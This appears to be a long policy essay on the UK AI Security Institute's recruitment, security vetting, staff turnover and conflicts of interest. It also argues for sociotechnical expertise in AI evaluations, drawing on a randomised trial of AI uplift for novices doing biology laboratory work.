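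Technical applicants send a CV and a short written statement. They then do one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, followed by two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. The tests let self-taught engineers compete with candidates from well-known employers. However, researchers in demanding jobs have to find an evening for the take-home test, and those with the best job prospects have the least need to do it.

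Non-technical applicants also face two to four interviews and sometimes a presentation or exercise. The institute has dropped the civil service habit of requiring answers in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), which puzzles outsiders.

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, thinks that some well-meant practices, such as name-blind recruitment and standardised panel assessments, hide the best specialists, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. In a small research field, a candidate's papers may be the best evidence of her ability, but they carry her name. A generalist panel asking fixed questions may also fail to recognise that a candidate is one of the few people who have built a particular kind of test. These practices exist to keep selectors' prejudices out of hiring, so dropping them could let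 those prejudices back in.

Wallich credits the institute with "Class Approvals", a pilot that speeds up hiring while keeping the same interview and oversight standards. The name suggests that officials approve a whole category of posts in advance instead of approving each appointment separately. If it works that way, it removes weeks of waiting just when a candidate is most likely to accept a rival offer.

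Candidates who receive an offer still face nationality rules, visas and security checks, which affect people very unequally. For technical posts, the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. For other posts, candidates must meet the civil service rules, for instance by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain in Britain or EU settled status. A Canadian policy analyst qualifies, while an American with the same experience usually does not, unless she already has the right to settle. Whether the institute may hire someone can therefore depend on whether it classes the job as technical. Its *Research Engineer* vacancy in the Societal Impacts team, for example, offered the technical pay levels and was open to applicants of any nationality.

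Every recruit needs a criminal record check and clearance under the baseline personnel security standard, which is an ordinary check of identity and right to work. The institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a Counter Terrorism Check. That check and the next level, Security Clearance, usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, which gives access to the most sensitive material, usually requires ten.

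An American engineer who moves from San Francisco for a 24-month post at the institute can get a visa and start work, but she may meet the residence requirement for a Counter Terrorism Check only as her term ends. Until then she can test models and write code, but colleagues with clearance handle the secret material, and part of the government can't use her expertise. Wallich described the same problem, that experts without a long history in Britain cannot share what they know in classified settings.

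The rules are strictest in the field where specialists are probably scarcest. In a chemical and biological vacancy, copied by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*, the institute required applicants who could meet the criteria for Developed Vetting and warned that this largely restricted the post to UK nationals. A state has good reason to guard knowledge about weapons, but the restriction means the institute mostly cannot recruit from the American companies and laboratories where many of these experts work, however good its offer.

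Wallich gives no numbers for these losses. The institute could count the applicants who withdraw at each stage and record which offers they take instead. Higher pay would not help much if most leave during vetting, nor would faster checks if most turn down the offer.

### Fellowships, training and grants

A government can also increase the number of people it might hire. Wallich now manages the Astra Fellowship at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit that works on AI safety. Fellows do research with a mentor, and that research gives future employers better evidence of their ability than an interview would. But fellows are not obliged to enter public service, and AI companies can read their work too. A fellowship helps a testing body most when the body's own staff do some of the mentoring and can make an offer quickly at the end.

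Training existing civil servants avoids the competition for pay. Wallich and a colleague at the institute developed a course on frontier AI that reached over 400 civil servants, about four times the institute's technical staff. It gave them enough foundational understanding to read an evaluation critically or ask a company a sensible question, but not to build a cyber range. Training does not replace specialists, but it saves them time because fewer colleagues need the basics explained.

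DSIT has tried options between training and permanent hiring. It brings in outside experts through an Expert Exchange Programme, and in 2025–26 it added an AI sourcing function to find leading AI talent for the government. The department's accounts describe both as successes but give no numbers for either.

Grants can fund researchers who wouldn't take a government job. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects of its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems do what people intend. Total funding, including money from partners, had reached £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project if all of it went to those 60. Grant holders keep their university or company posts, so the institute doesn't need to match their salaries or sponsor their visas. But it can't move them onto an urgent test of a new model, and their results may come long after the model is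 released.

### Why people leave

Neither DSIT's performance summary nor the institute's website gives a turnover rate, so the only evidence is known departures, nearly all of them senior. Nitarshan Rajkumar, DSIT's first frontier AI researcher, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ollie Ilott as director. In September 2026 Leung moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair, an appointment recorded in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were running the institute.

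This is a lot of leadership change in three years, although some of it is promotion, and civil servants often change jobs anyway. It still matters to recruits, because someone who accepts a job to work with a particular director may find that the director has moved on by the time their visa is approved.

Irving left for family reasons. He wanted to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit for alignment research there, while continuing to advise the institute. He called it his favourite job to date and thought that working in government had in many ways become easier, because good results earned the staff more freedom. The San Francisco office that the institute once planned might have allowed him to stay. The 2026 careers page lists London and six other British cities and towns as locations, but none in California.

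Wallich was more critical. He said rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff, though he did not give this as his reason for leaving. A researcher who has outgrown her level may have to wait for a more senior post to open, while a company that wants to keep her can quickly raise her pay.

Reorganisation is another likely cause of departures. In July 2026 the new Burnham government decided to disband DSIT and fold its work into a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, asked for reassurance that the institute would keep up its momentum, since such a change takes 12 months and "12 months is an eternity in AI". The institute's researchers will notice if a new finance team takes months to approve a contract, even if they don't care which department employs them.

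None of these accounts cites pay as a reason for leaving. This is weak evidence that pay did not matter, since people rarely announce that they left for money, and the lowest-paid staff have written nothing. Fixed terms also make some departures automatic, so high turnover would not by itself show that staff were unhappy. It would be more useful to know how many people turn down an extension, and how many of those go to companies.

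## Does hiring from AI companies weaken independence?

A government tester needs to know how companies train their models, how the safeguards work and how to draw out abilities that an ordinary user would miss. People learn most of this by working for a developer, as Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving did, or for one of a few AI safety organisations. Ministers created the institute so that companies would not be left to assess their own models, but they then hired some of the companies' former staff to do the testing.

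A tester may own shares in a company whose model she tests, or she may hope to work there next. Another tester may have no stake in the company but share its staff's views on which dangers matter. These concerns need different remedies, since selling shares would not change a tester's views on the risk of human extinction.

### Ian Hogarth's investments

Hogarth chaired the institute unpaid and remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. According to the transcript of his September hearing, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, reviewed every investment he had made and worked out which ones fell within the taskforce's scope and what to do about them. Hogarth admitted there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then selling valuable shares.

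The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wanted the public to see how Hogarth and Munby had handled the conflicts of interest. Munby (2023) replied that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and would stay private.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later published the main terms in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register updated in February 2025. It lists four holdings directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from his Stability AI shares.

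The agreement set the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair. If a stake was worth £100,000 that month and £150,000 when he sold it, he would receive £100,000. Without this rule, a chair could profit from his own announcements by choosing when to sell. Hogarth probably gave up a lot of money, because by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion, according to the Greek news report *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες* from Dnews.

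He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to pass on confidential information. He could keep working for Plural but had to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. The terms exempted interests he held only as a minority passive investor in a pooled fund.

Hogarth sold his shares in Faculty too, although the department considered the company out of scope. The register gives no date for the sale, so readers can't tell whether he still owned the shares when the taskforce signed its contract with Faculty in October 2023. If he did, the procurement rule should have kept him out of the decision. A contractor can still profit from a testing body's choices without building a frontier model, so a review of holdings should cover likely suppliers as well as developers.

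These are strict terms for an unpaid chair. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) found no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the government's later shift towards AI safety. The committee discussed the matter privately with Munby and was reassured, but it objected that the government had set no deadline for confirming the measures were complete and had published too little about them.

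### Is declaring interests enough?

The same report warned of regulatory capture, in which officials come to favour an industry's interests over the public's. Lobbying can cause it, but so can a lack of technical knowledge, which leaves officials dependent on a narrow pool of private experts. The committee suggested several safeguards for DSIT and the regulators:

- measuring how new policies and standards affect competition
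- having insiders and outsiders argue against draft policies
- training officials in the technology
- publishing proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation

For high-profile appointees, the committee wanted a public statement within six months confirming that the agreed measures were in place.

The Secretary of State, Donelan (2024), replied in April that everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, and that the department handled these under a process agreed with the permanent secretary. Stowell (2024) was disappointed and wrote that the safeguards needed to "go beyond declaring interests". In a second letter, Donelan (2024) said the government had brought in technical experts "without compromising our impartiality". She added that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation.

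Donelan had a point about expertise. If officials are vulnerable to capture because they know too little, hiring people who can check a company's claims reduces that risk, even if those people once worked for the company. But Stowell was right that declarations of interests have limits. They can reveal a shareholding, but probably not a hope of future work, and certainly not an assumption that the whole team shares.

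The argument that the institute doesn't regulate has also weakened since Andy Burnham gave it the job of drafting international standards. A standard that required months of expensive testing would be much easier for OpenAI to meet than for a start-up, so the people drafting it could favour large companies without intending to.

### The next job

The institute has advertised posts with a commitment of at least 24 months, and the companies whose models it tests are obvious employers for people who leave. A researcher in this position might soften a finding or, more likely, decide not to argue over a disputed sentence in a report. The incentive can also work the other way, because finding a serious flaw is a good way to impress a company that wants skilled testers. Outsiders would struggle to detect either effect, and the known job moves provide little evidence because they mostly involve senior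 people.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, soon after leaving government. Dnews reports that Rishi Sunak, the former UK prime minister, has taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. George Osborne, a former chancellor, went to OpenAI. Leung has stayed in government, and in September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would also be security adviser to its AI Taskforce. Irving left the institute to start a non-profit.

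Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused the most trouble. After his work on the taskforce, he wrote the government's AI action plan. By 2026 he was chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money. On 31 July officials learned that he planned to join Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside the United States. They decided he could hold both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it, according to the science minister, McDonald (2026).

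The appointment became public on 2 September. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, objected that Clifford's inside knowledge of AI policy gave Anthropic a huge advantage so soon after he had left Downing Street. Clifford said that countries wanted real control over the technology and that his job was to make Anthropic a genuine partner in this. On 6 September he decided to resign from ARIA, saying he did not want his new role to distract from its work.

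McDonald agreed that Clifford could stay for two more months, until 6 November, while the department looked for a successor, but on tighter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies. McDonald told another committee that he had asked officials to consider stronger processes for managing conflicts of interest in his department.

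Clifford was not on the institute's staff, but recusal could fail at the institute for similar reasons. ARIA funds many kinds of science, so its chair could avoid one AI company fairly easily. But the institute tests models from only a few leading developers, so a research director who had to avoid both Anthropic and OpenAI would miss much of the work.

### What the rules require of leavers

The business appointment rules, which cover the taskforce's appointees, broadly require ministers and senior officials to seek advice before taking an outside job within two years of leaving government. More junior staff usually face a shorter period and need permission only if the new job is close to their old work. The government can approve the job, ask the person to wait, or set conditions such as a ban on lobbying former colleagues.

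Munby later went through the process herself. The Civil Service Commission's *Paid appointment with the Advertising Standards Agency* (2025) concerns her application to become an independent reviewer of advertising rulings. In *Paid application with Arqiva*, Stuart (2026) considered her application for a part-time directorship at a communications company. Some senior leavers therefore do apply, and the public can read the advice they receive.

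Donelan, who had set up the AI Safety Institute as Secretary of State, applied too. The *Advice Letter Michelle Donelan Advisor Fullbrook Strategies* found "clear overlap" between her former ministerial brief and a job advising on online safety and free speech, but recommended conditions instead of opposing the appointment. It also noted that Fullbrook, although not a technology company, might represent companies in the field.

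Enforcement is weak. The committee that advised on the most senior cases until October 2025 couldn't block a job or fine anyone who ignored it, so it relied mainly on publicity. Publicity puts some pressure on a former minister but very little on an engineer who isn't publicly known. Judging by their base salaries, most of the institute's technical staff rank below the senior civil service, so their own department handles their cases, and outsiders seldom learn what it decided. Without naming anyone, the institute could publish how many technical staff leave for companies, how many of them had tested their new employer's models, and what conditions it set.

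### Paul Christiano's appointments

An adviser may also have an interest in an organisation that the government might hire. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) after leaving OpenAI. In September 2023 he joined the taskforce's advisory board, and at the same time ARC Evals, then a team within ARC, became one of the taskforce's first partners. Hogarth introduced him to the Lords that month as "formerly of OpenAI" and did not mention ARC.

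Christiano was therefore advising a public body working with part of his own organisation. ARC was a non-profit, so he had no shares in it, but founders tend to think their organisation's methods are the right ones. Munby wrote that all appointments followed the department's conflicts policy, but she gave details only for Hogarth. The public evidence does not show whether the taskforce paid ARC Evals or whether Christiano stayed out of discussions about it. Publishing a note that answered both questions would have taken almost no effort.

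ARC Evals became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023. The UK institute intends to use METR for an independent review of its 2026 security incident. METR's experience makes it a sensible choice, but adding a second reviewer that has never worked with the institute would make the review more convincing.

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of the US AI Safety Institute, were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and some of its largest donors fund work on catastrophic AI risk.

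The Commerce Department confirmed in April 2024 that Christiano would be the US institute's head of AI safety. It is much less certain that staff threatened to resign over his appointment, because that report relied on at least two anonymous sources. The report is evidence that some staff objected, but it doesn't show how many did or whether anyone left because of him.

### Which risks seem worth testing

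Critics of the British body had made a similar complaint. The Lords report twice cites a September 2023 Politico article whose headline claimed that "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping Sunak's AI plans. The critics the report quotes directly worried more about commercial motives. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that dominant companies would distract policymakers "with far-off, improbable risks".

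Andreessen Horowitz has an interest of its own, since it invests in AI companies that new rules might burden. The evidence that effective altruists influenced the taskforce is mixed. Its first call for staff circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum, which helps explain where some applicants came from but doesn't show who set the priorities. The advisory board also included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and a practising GP.

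Hogarth defended the focus on security as "a sequencing challenge". He told the Lords that ignoring cyber and biological risks could have serious consequences, and that the taskforce would expand its work in other areas at the same time. But he also said that people inside the frontier AI community had started to point to these risks. This gives the critics some support, because a government that relies on AI developers to identify risks may overlook problems that developers find less interesting or more embarrassing.

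Later results support Hogarth's view of hacking. By the end of 2026, models had completed attacks on every simulated company network described earlier, so this risk was neither distant nor unlikely. The results don't settle whether AI might threaten human survival, a concern the Lords committee called exaggerated in 2024, or whether the taskforce was right to leave other harms until later.

### What each remedy would cost

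| Remedy | Concern it addresses | Likely cost in applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shares | Financial interest | High for people with valuable company shares |
| Recusal | Ties to a particular company | Low, unless it removes most of the job |
| Waiting period after leaving | Future employment | High if unpaid, much lower if paid |
| Published interests | Mainly financial interest | Low if staff can declare broad bands |
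| Wider recruitment | Shared assumptions | None, but new staff may need training |

Hogarth's terms would be hard to apply to ordinary researchers. He was a wealthy investor, whereas an engineer's shares in her former employer may be most of her savings, and if the company is private, she may not be free to sell them when she wants to. It would be fairer to keep a junior tester off her former employer's models until she can sell. But a research director who helps decide what the institute publishes about every company should have to sell.

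Waiting periods are affordable if the government pays researchers' salaries during them. Suppose a researcher on £110,000 must wait six months before joining a company whose models she has tested. Paying her salary for that time would cost £55,000. If the institute pays her nothing and the company is offering ten times her salary, as in Hogarth's estimate, she forgoes £550,000 in pay and would have been unwise to take the institute's job. With 100 technical staff staying for two years on average, about 50 would leave each year. If half of them went to companies they had tested, paying them to wait would cost about £1.4 million a year before pensions and tax, or 2 per cent of the institute's annual budget.

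Even with pay, six months is a long time to be away from frontier AI. A less burdensome rule would require staff to report job talks as soon as they begin and stop testing that company immediately. American federal employees already have to stay out of matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. The proposed rule wouldn't apply to someone who only hopes for an offer, but it would cover the weeks when the temptation to favor the company is greatest, and few honest applicants would object.

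None of these rules helps much with shared assumptions. The institute could recruit more people from outside the companies and AI safety organisations, and ask some of them to challenge its plans, as the Lords committee suggested. They would need a say before the team decides what to test, because reviewing the finished results would be too late to change which risk the team measured.

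## What does sociotechnical expertise add to a test?

Recruiting from outside AI companies helps a testing body only if the recruits can do work that its engineers would skip or do badly. Critics of narrowly technical teams usually ask for more sociotechnical expertise, meaning knowledge of people and institutions as well as technology. The term covers both statisticians who run experiments and anthropologists who observe people at work, and a testing body may need one much more than the other.

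### From coal mines to AI

The term "sociotechnical" comes from British coal mining. In 1949 researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London were looking for ways to raise industrial productivity without much new equipment. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that output in the newly nationalised mines had not kept pace with mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20 per cent, and men were leaving for factory jobs. In the mechanised parts of a pit, each man typically did a single task under strict supervision.

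At one colliery in South Yorkshire, the miners on a new seam worked in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves, as miners had done before the machines came. They had few accidents and high output. Trist concluded that there is more than one way to organise the people who use a machine, and that results depend on how well the equipment and the organisation fit together. He therefore studied the two as a single "socio-technical" system.

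*A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024) traces the idea from there into management, software design and the history of technology. The idea has since reached AI policy. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical", and the UK institute's founding paper uses the word too. Chen and Metcalf complain that officials and companies use the word loosely, sometimes to mean "ethical" and sometimes anything engineers find too messy. They regard the sociotechnical approach as a method of observing how a technology works in its real setting, which supplements technical testing.

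### Four kinds of expert

Suppose a testing body wants to know whether a chatbot could talk people into sending money to a fraudster. At least four kinds of expert could help, each doing quite different work.

A quantitative social scientist, such as an experimental psychologist or a survey statistician, would run the experiment. She would decide how many volunteers she needs, assign them at random to talk to the chatbot or to a human persuader, and work out whether a difference between the groups could be due to chance.

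A qualitative researcher studies fewer people more closely, through interviews and observation. He might learn from fraud victims that the deception usually took weeks, in which case an experiment with a ten-minute chat would miss the danger. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (Oduro and Kneese, 2024) describes a study of this type, in which researchers at the University of Washington recorded their own use of generative AI over several months to find out how accessible it was. They found subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of the results, which few engineers would have thought to test for beforehand.

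An ethicist would examine the value judgements in the test. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) points out that every evaluation involves such judgements, from choosing which harm to measure to setting the score that counts as safe enough. It says these thresholds need a legitimate source, such as an expert group or a democratic institution. A staff ethicist should therefore set out the options for ministers and let them decide. She could also advise on how far experimenters may deceive their volunteers.

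People with experience of an affected community, in this case former fraud victims, can spot what the designers left out. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) call them "experiential experts" in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They describe a test for demeaning language whose designers forget that calling disabled people "inspirational" can be demeaning. The Tavistock researchers also depended on someone with direct experience. The miners did not welcome a team sent by the National Coal Board, and Trist heard about the unusual seam from Ken Bamforth, a trainee at the institute who had once worked at that colliery.

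Only some of these people need permanent jobs. A body that runs human experiments every year should employ someone to design them, but it needs fraud victims for only a few days at a time, and a different group for the next test. It should pay these participants, since Weidinger and colleagues warn that taking part takes time and labour from communities.

### Why test more than the model?

In July 2023 the journal *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate, and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. They mentioned Britain's new taskforce as a sign of where governments were turning for answers, and members of the British Parliament later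 made a similar complaint. Lazar did not want to drive out the technical researchers, and that November he helped to organise a meeting between them and researchers on fairness and ethics, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) records.

The argument for sociotechnical expertise assumes that harm depends on users and institutions as well as on the model. Oduro and Kneese support this with two crashes during public tests of self-driving vehicles. American accident investigators found that the vehicles had suitable safety features but that the human operators used them rarely or hesitantly, so an engineer who tested only the features would have passed both vehicles.

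The next premise is that tests of the model alone leave these factors out. This is true by definition, but how much they leave out varies. In the UK institute's cyber ranges, the model carries out the attack itself, so the skill of the person who starts it hardly matters. However, the range called The Last Ones had no defenders, so it left out an institutional factor, namely how fast a company's staff respond to an alarm.

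The argument that a body which tests only models will misjudge harm holds only if the missing factors are large enough to change the answer and officials read the score as an estimate of harm. Officials can avoid that misreading by claiming less for the score, as the UK institute did in its report on Claude Mythos Preview. A low score can also be informative without a human study. If a model can't answer basic questions about viruses even when skilled testers try hard to draw the answers out, it is unlikely to be much use to a novice. High scores are harder to interpret because they may or may not translate into harm.

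Lazar and Nelson's "only" is therefore too strong, because a better filter for dangerous requests reduces some risks whether or not a social scientist helped build it. But a government will need evidence about people to know how much danger a capable model adds.

Weidinger and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, divide that evidence into three layers. The table below uses their biological examples, and its last column lists the staff their recommended methods would require.

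| Layer | What testers examine | Biological example | Staff who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its outputs | Can the model produce harmful biological information? | Engineers, biologists |
| Human interaction | People using the model | How much difficulty do people have in putting that information to malicious use? | Experimental psychologists, qualitative researchers |
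| Systemic impact | Effects on society, the economy and the environment | How might a hazard made with that information spread? | Epidemiologists, economists, forecasters |

The same model can look different at each layer. A model that often states falsehoods scores badly on capability tests for misinformation. Whether it deceives anyone depends partly on how clearly the product labels its output, and the effect on public knowledge depends on whether a country has fact-checkers and news sources that people trust. Testers can work on all three layers at once.

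Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations that existed in October 2023 and found few in the second and third layers. Their count is three years old, so it better describes the field when the first government testers were hiring than the field now.

### What is the test measuring?

A human study can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures, and social scientists have long worried about it because they study things like ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly. Wallach and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, think AI testers have the same problem and tend to jump from a broad idea straight to a set of questions. They recommend separating four levels, which work as follows if a testing body wants to find out how persuasive a model is:

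1. The background concept is everything people might mean by "persuasive", such as changing opinions, obtaining money or keeping someone talking.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, for example the increase in the share of volunteers who give part of their study payment to a stranger after a conversation.
3. The measurement instruments are the instructions to volunteers, the payment system and the rule for counting a gift.
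4. The measurements are the results, perhaps 12 gifts per 100 volunteers with the model and 7 per 100 with a human persuader.

The same models could rank in a different order under another definition at the second level, such as movement on a scale of political opinion. A minister who reads that a model is "highly persuasive" needs to know which definition the testers chose. The definition is in plain language, so a fraud investigator who can't read the code can still object to it.

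The testers then have to check whether they can trust the measurements. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity, several of which suggest practical checks. If the score rises and falls with an established measure of persuasion, that is evidence of convergent validity. If it mostly tracks the length of the model's messages, the test is probably measuring verbosity and lacks discriminant validity. If it helps predict which models criminals go on to use, it has predictive validity. Wallach and colleagues also include the consequences of measuring, such as the distress of people who have to read abusive text all day.

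All of this also applies to technical topics. Wallach and colleagues note that the popular tests of mathematical reasoning are based on different ideas of what it is. On some of these tests, a model also scores higher the more often particular numbers appeared in its training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

"Dangerous" is harder to define than "persuasive". In biology, a dangerous model might be one that can supply hazardous facts, troubleshoot an expert's failed experiment, or enable more people to carry out such experiments. Most quick tests measure knowledge or troubleshooting, but governments mainly fear that more people will be able to do the work.

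### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that increase directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The work imitated the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants handled a type of virus that doctors use in gene therapy. The core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

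The organisers randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, including YouTube, but the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody received written procedures or help from staff, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

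Results on a knowledge benchmark would have suggested a large effect. As Hong and colleagues note, leading models were already beating experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, so the AI group had something like an expert adviser. The trial's planners expected AI to more than double the success rate, as did the specialists and experienced forecasters who made separate predictions.

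| Core laboratory sequence | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Specialists' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Five of 76 beginners succeeded without AI, and four of 77 succeeded with it. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the difference is no evidence that AI did harm. The low success rates in both groups are better evidence that the work was much harder for beginners than the experts had thought.

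The AI group did better on some individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. They estimated a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 (a drop of about a quarter) and 2.62, and a probability of about 86 per cent that AI gave any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

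For the core sequence as a whole, the same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in every 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 87 would succeed with AI, but the true number could be as low as 46 or as high as 155. These figures are more useful to a minister than an AI model's score on a virology exam.

The trial also gave some reasons for the gap between exam and laboratory results. In the DNA task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, and the novices did not know enough to notice. The AI group made their first requests for materials sooner than the control group but were right about as often. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to copy from a video than from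 text. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less confident in the models, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Studies that include human participants can still reach different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices answered biology questions and wrote code at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The tasks and participants differed from those in the laboratory experiment, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But both experiments measured people using AI, and someone who had read only the computer-based one would have expected AI to help far more in the laboratory than it did. The choice of task, which is a question of construct validity, mattered at least as much as the presence of a user.

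Hong and colleagues could not determine how large the benefit is. Their trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as theirs had. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. On the other hand, a determined group might include a trained biologist who could spot the models' mistakes, and later models may make fewer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as the worst case.

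The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading AI companies, was one of the funders. It had a seat on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted it on parts of the design, but it had no authority over them. The researchers registered the main comparison in advance and hid the group assignments from the judges, which limited what a funder could have influenced. A government body might still prefer to pay for the next trial itself.

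The trial is a strong reason to hire people who can design and analyse experiments, because its methods come mostly from medicine and experimental psychology. It is also a fair reason to hire a qualitative researcher, since surveys and chat logs explained much of the result. Ethical judgement mattered at the end, when the advisory board weighed the risks of publication before authorising it. The trial provides no evidence about the value of consulting affected communities, whose knowledge matters more for harms such as discrimination.

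### Objections

Some managers will say that "sociotechnical" is too broad a term to hire for, and the term is broad. Even early on, Fred Emery, whose work Trist describes, wanted to restrict it to organisations that depend on equipment for their output, and Trist agreed that "not all social systems are socio-technical". The modern use is wider still. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* lists data sets, models, organisational processes and professional training as places to reduce harm, and no single recruit will understand all of them.

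A vacancy for a "sociotechnical expert" would attract people with little in common, and the selectors would have no way to rank them. Advertising for a specific task, such as designing randomised studies of novices using AI, would avoid this problem. Oduro and Kneese add that governments should offer some posts to social scientists and humanities scholars without requiring technical skills. This makes sense for an interviewer, who can work alongside an engineer. It makes less sense for the only social scientist in a small team, who would have to rely on colleagues to explain what the model had done.

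Machine-learning staff can also learn the methods. Wallach and colleagues concede that a team can use their framework without consulting a social scientist, although they advise against it when the stakes are high. An engineer with good statistics could learn to randomise volunteers in an afternoon, but learning what usually goes wrong takes longer, and a poor measure can look sound. For example, Weidinger and colleagues cite a test for harmful stereotypes that counted associations between pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon". A computer could score it consistently, but part of the score had nothing to do with harm.

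Cost is another reason to put social scientists on the testing team. Engineers who can draw out a model's full ability are the people a government finds hardest to recruit, so it is wasteful to have them spend months learning survey design. Sending them a report from an outside social scientist is cheaper but may not change what they do. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) conclude from two case studies that research of this kind enters AI policy through working relationships, and that "translating" the findings for officials is not enough. Two cases can't prove much, but the conclusion is plausible because an experiment is hard to correct after it has finished.

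A stronger objection is that wider harms are the responsibility of other regulators. A financial regulator understands lending and a medicines regulator understands hospitals, and both have legal powers that the UK institute lacks. Weidinger and colleagues would make developers mainly responsible for testing capabilities and leave most of the work on human interaction to the companies that build products on the models. They see governments and other outsiders as best placed to study systemic effects, with help from specialists in fields such as finance and public health. Leaving capability tests mainly to developers raises the conflict of interest that led governments to set up testing bodies, and the proposal comes from a developer's own staff. Weidinger and colleagues do, however, see good reasons for independent auditors to repeat these tests.

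The objection holds for harms such as job losses, which a testing body has no special means of studying, but not for biological weapons or hacking. The body already has the task of testing for those risks, and it still needs to know what people can do with a model. Regulators also tend to see a product after its release, when the testing body may have had the model for weeks. It would make sense for the testing body to study human use for the risks it already covers and pass early warnings about other risks to the regulators of the sectors affected.

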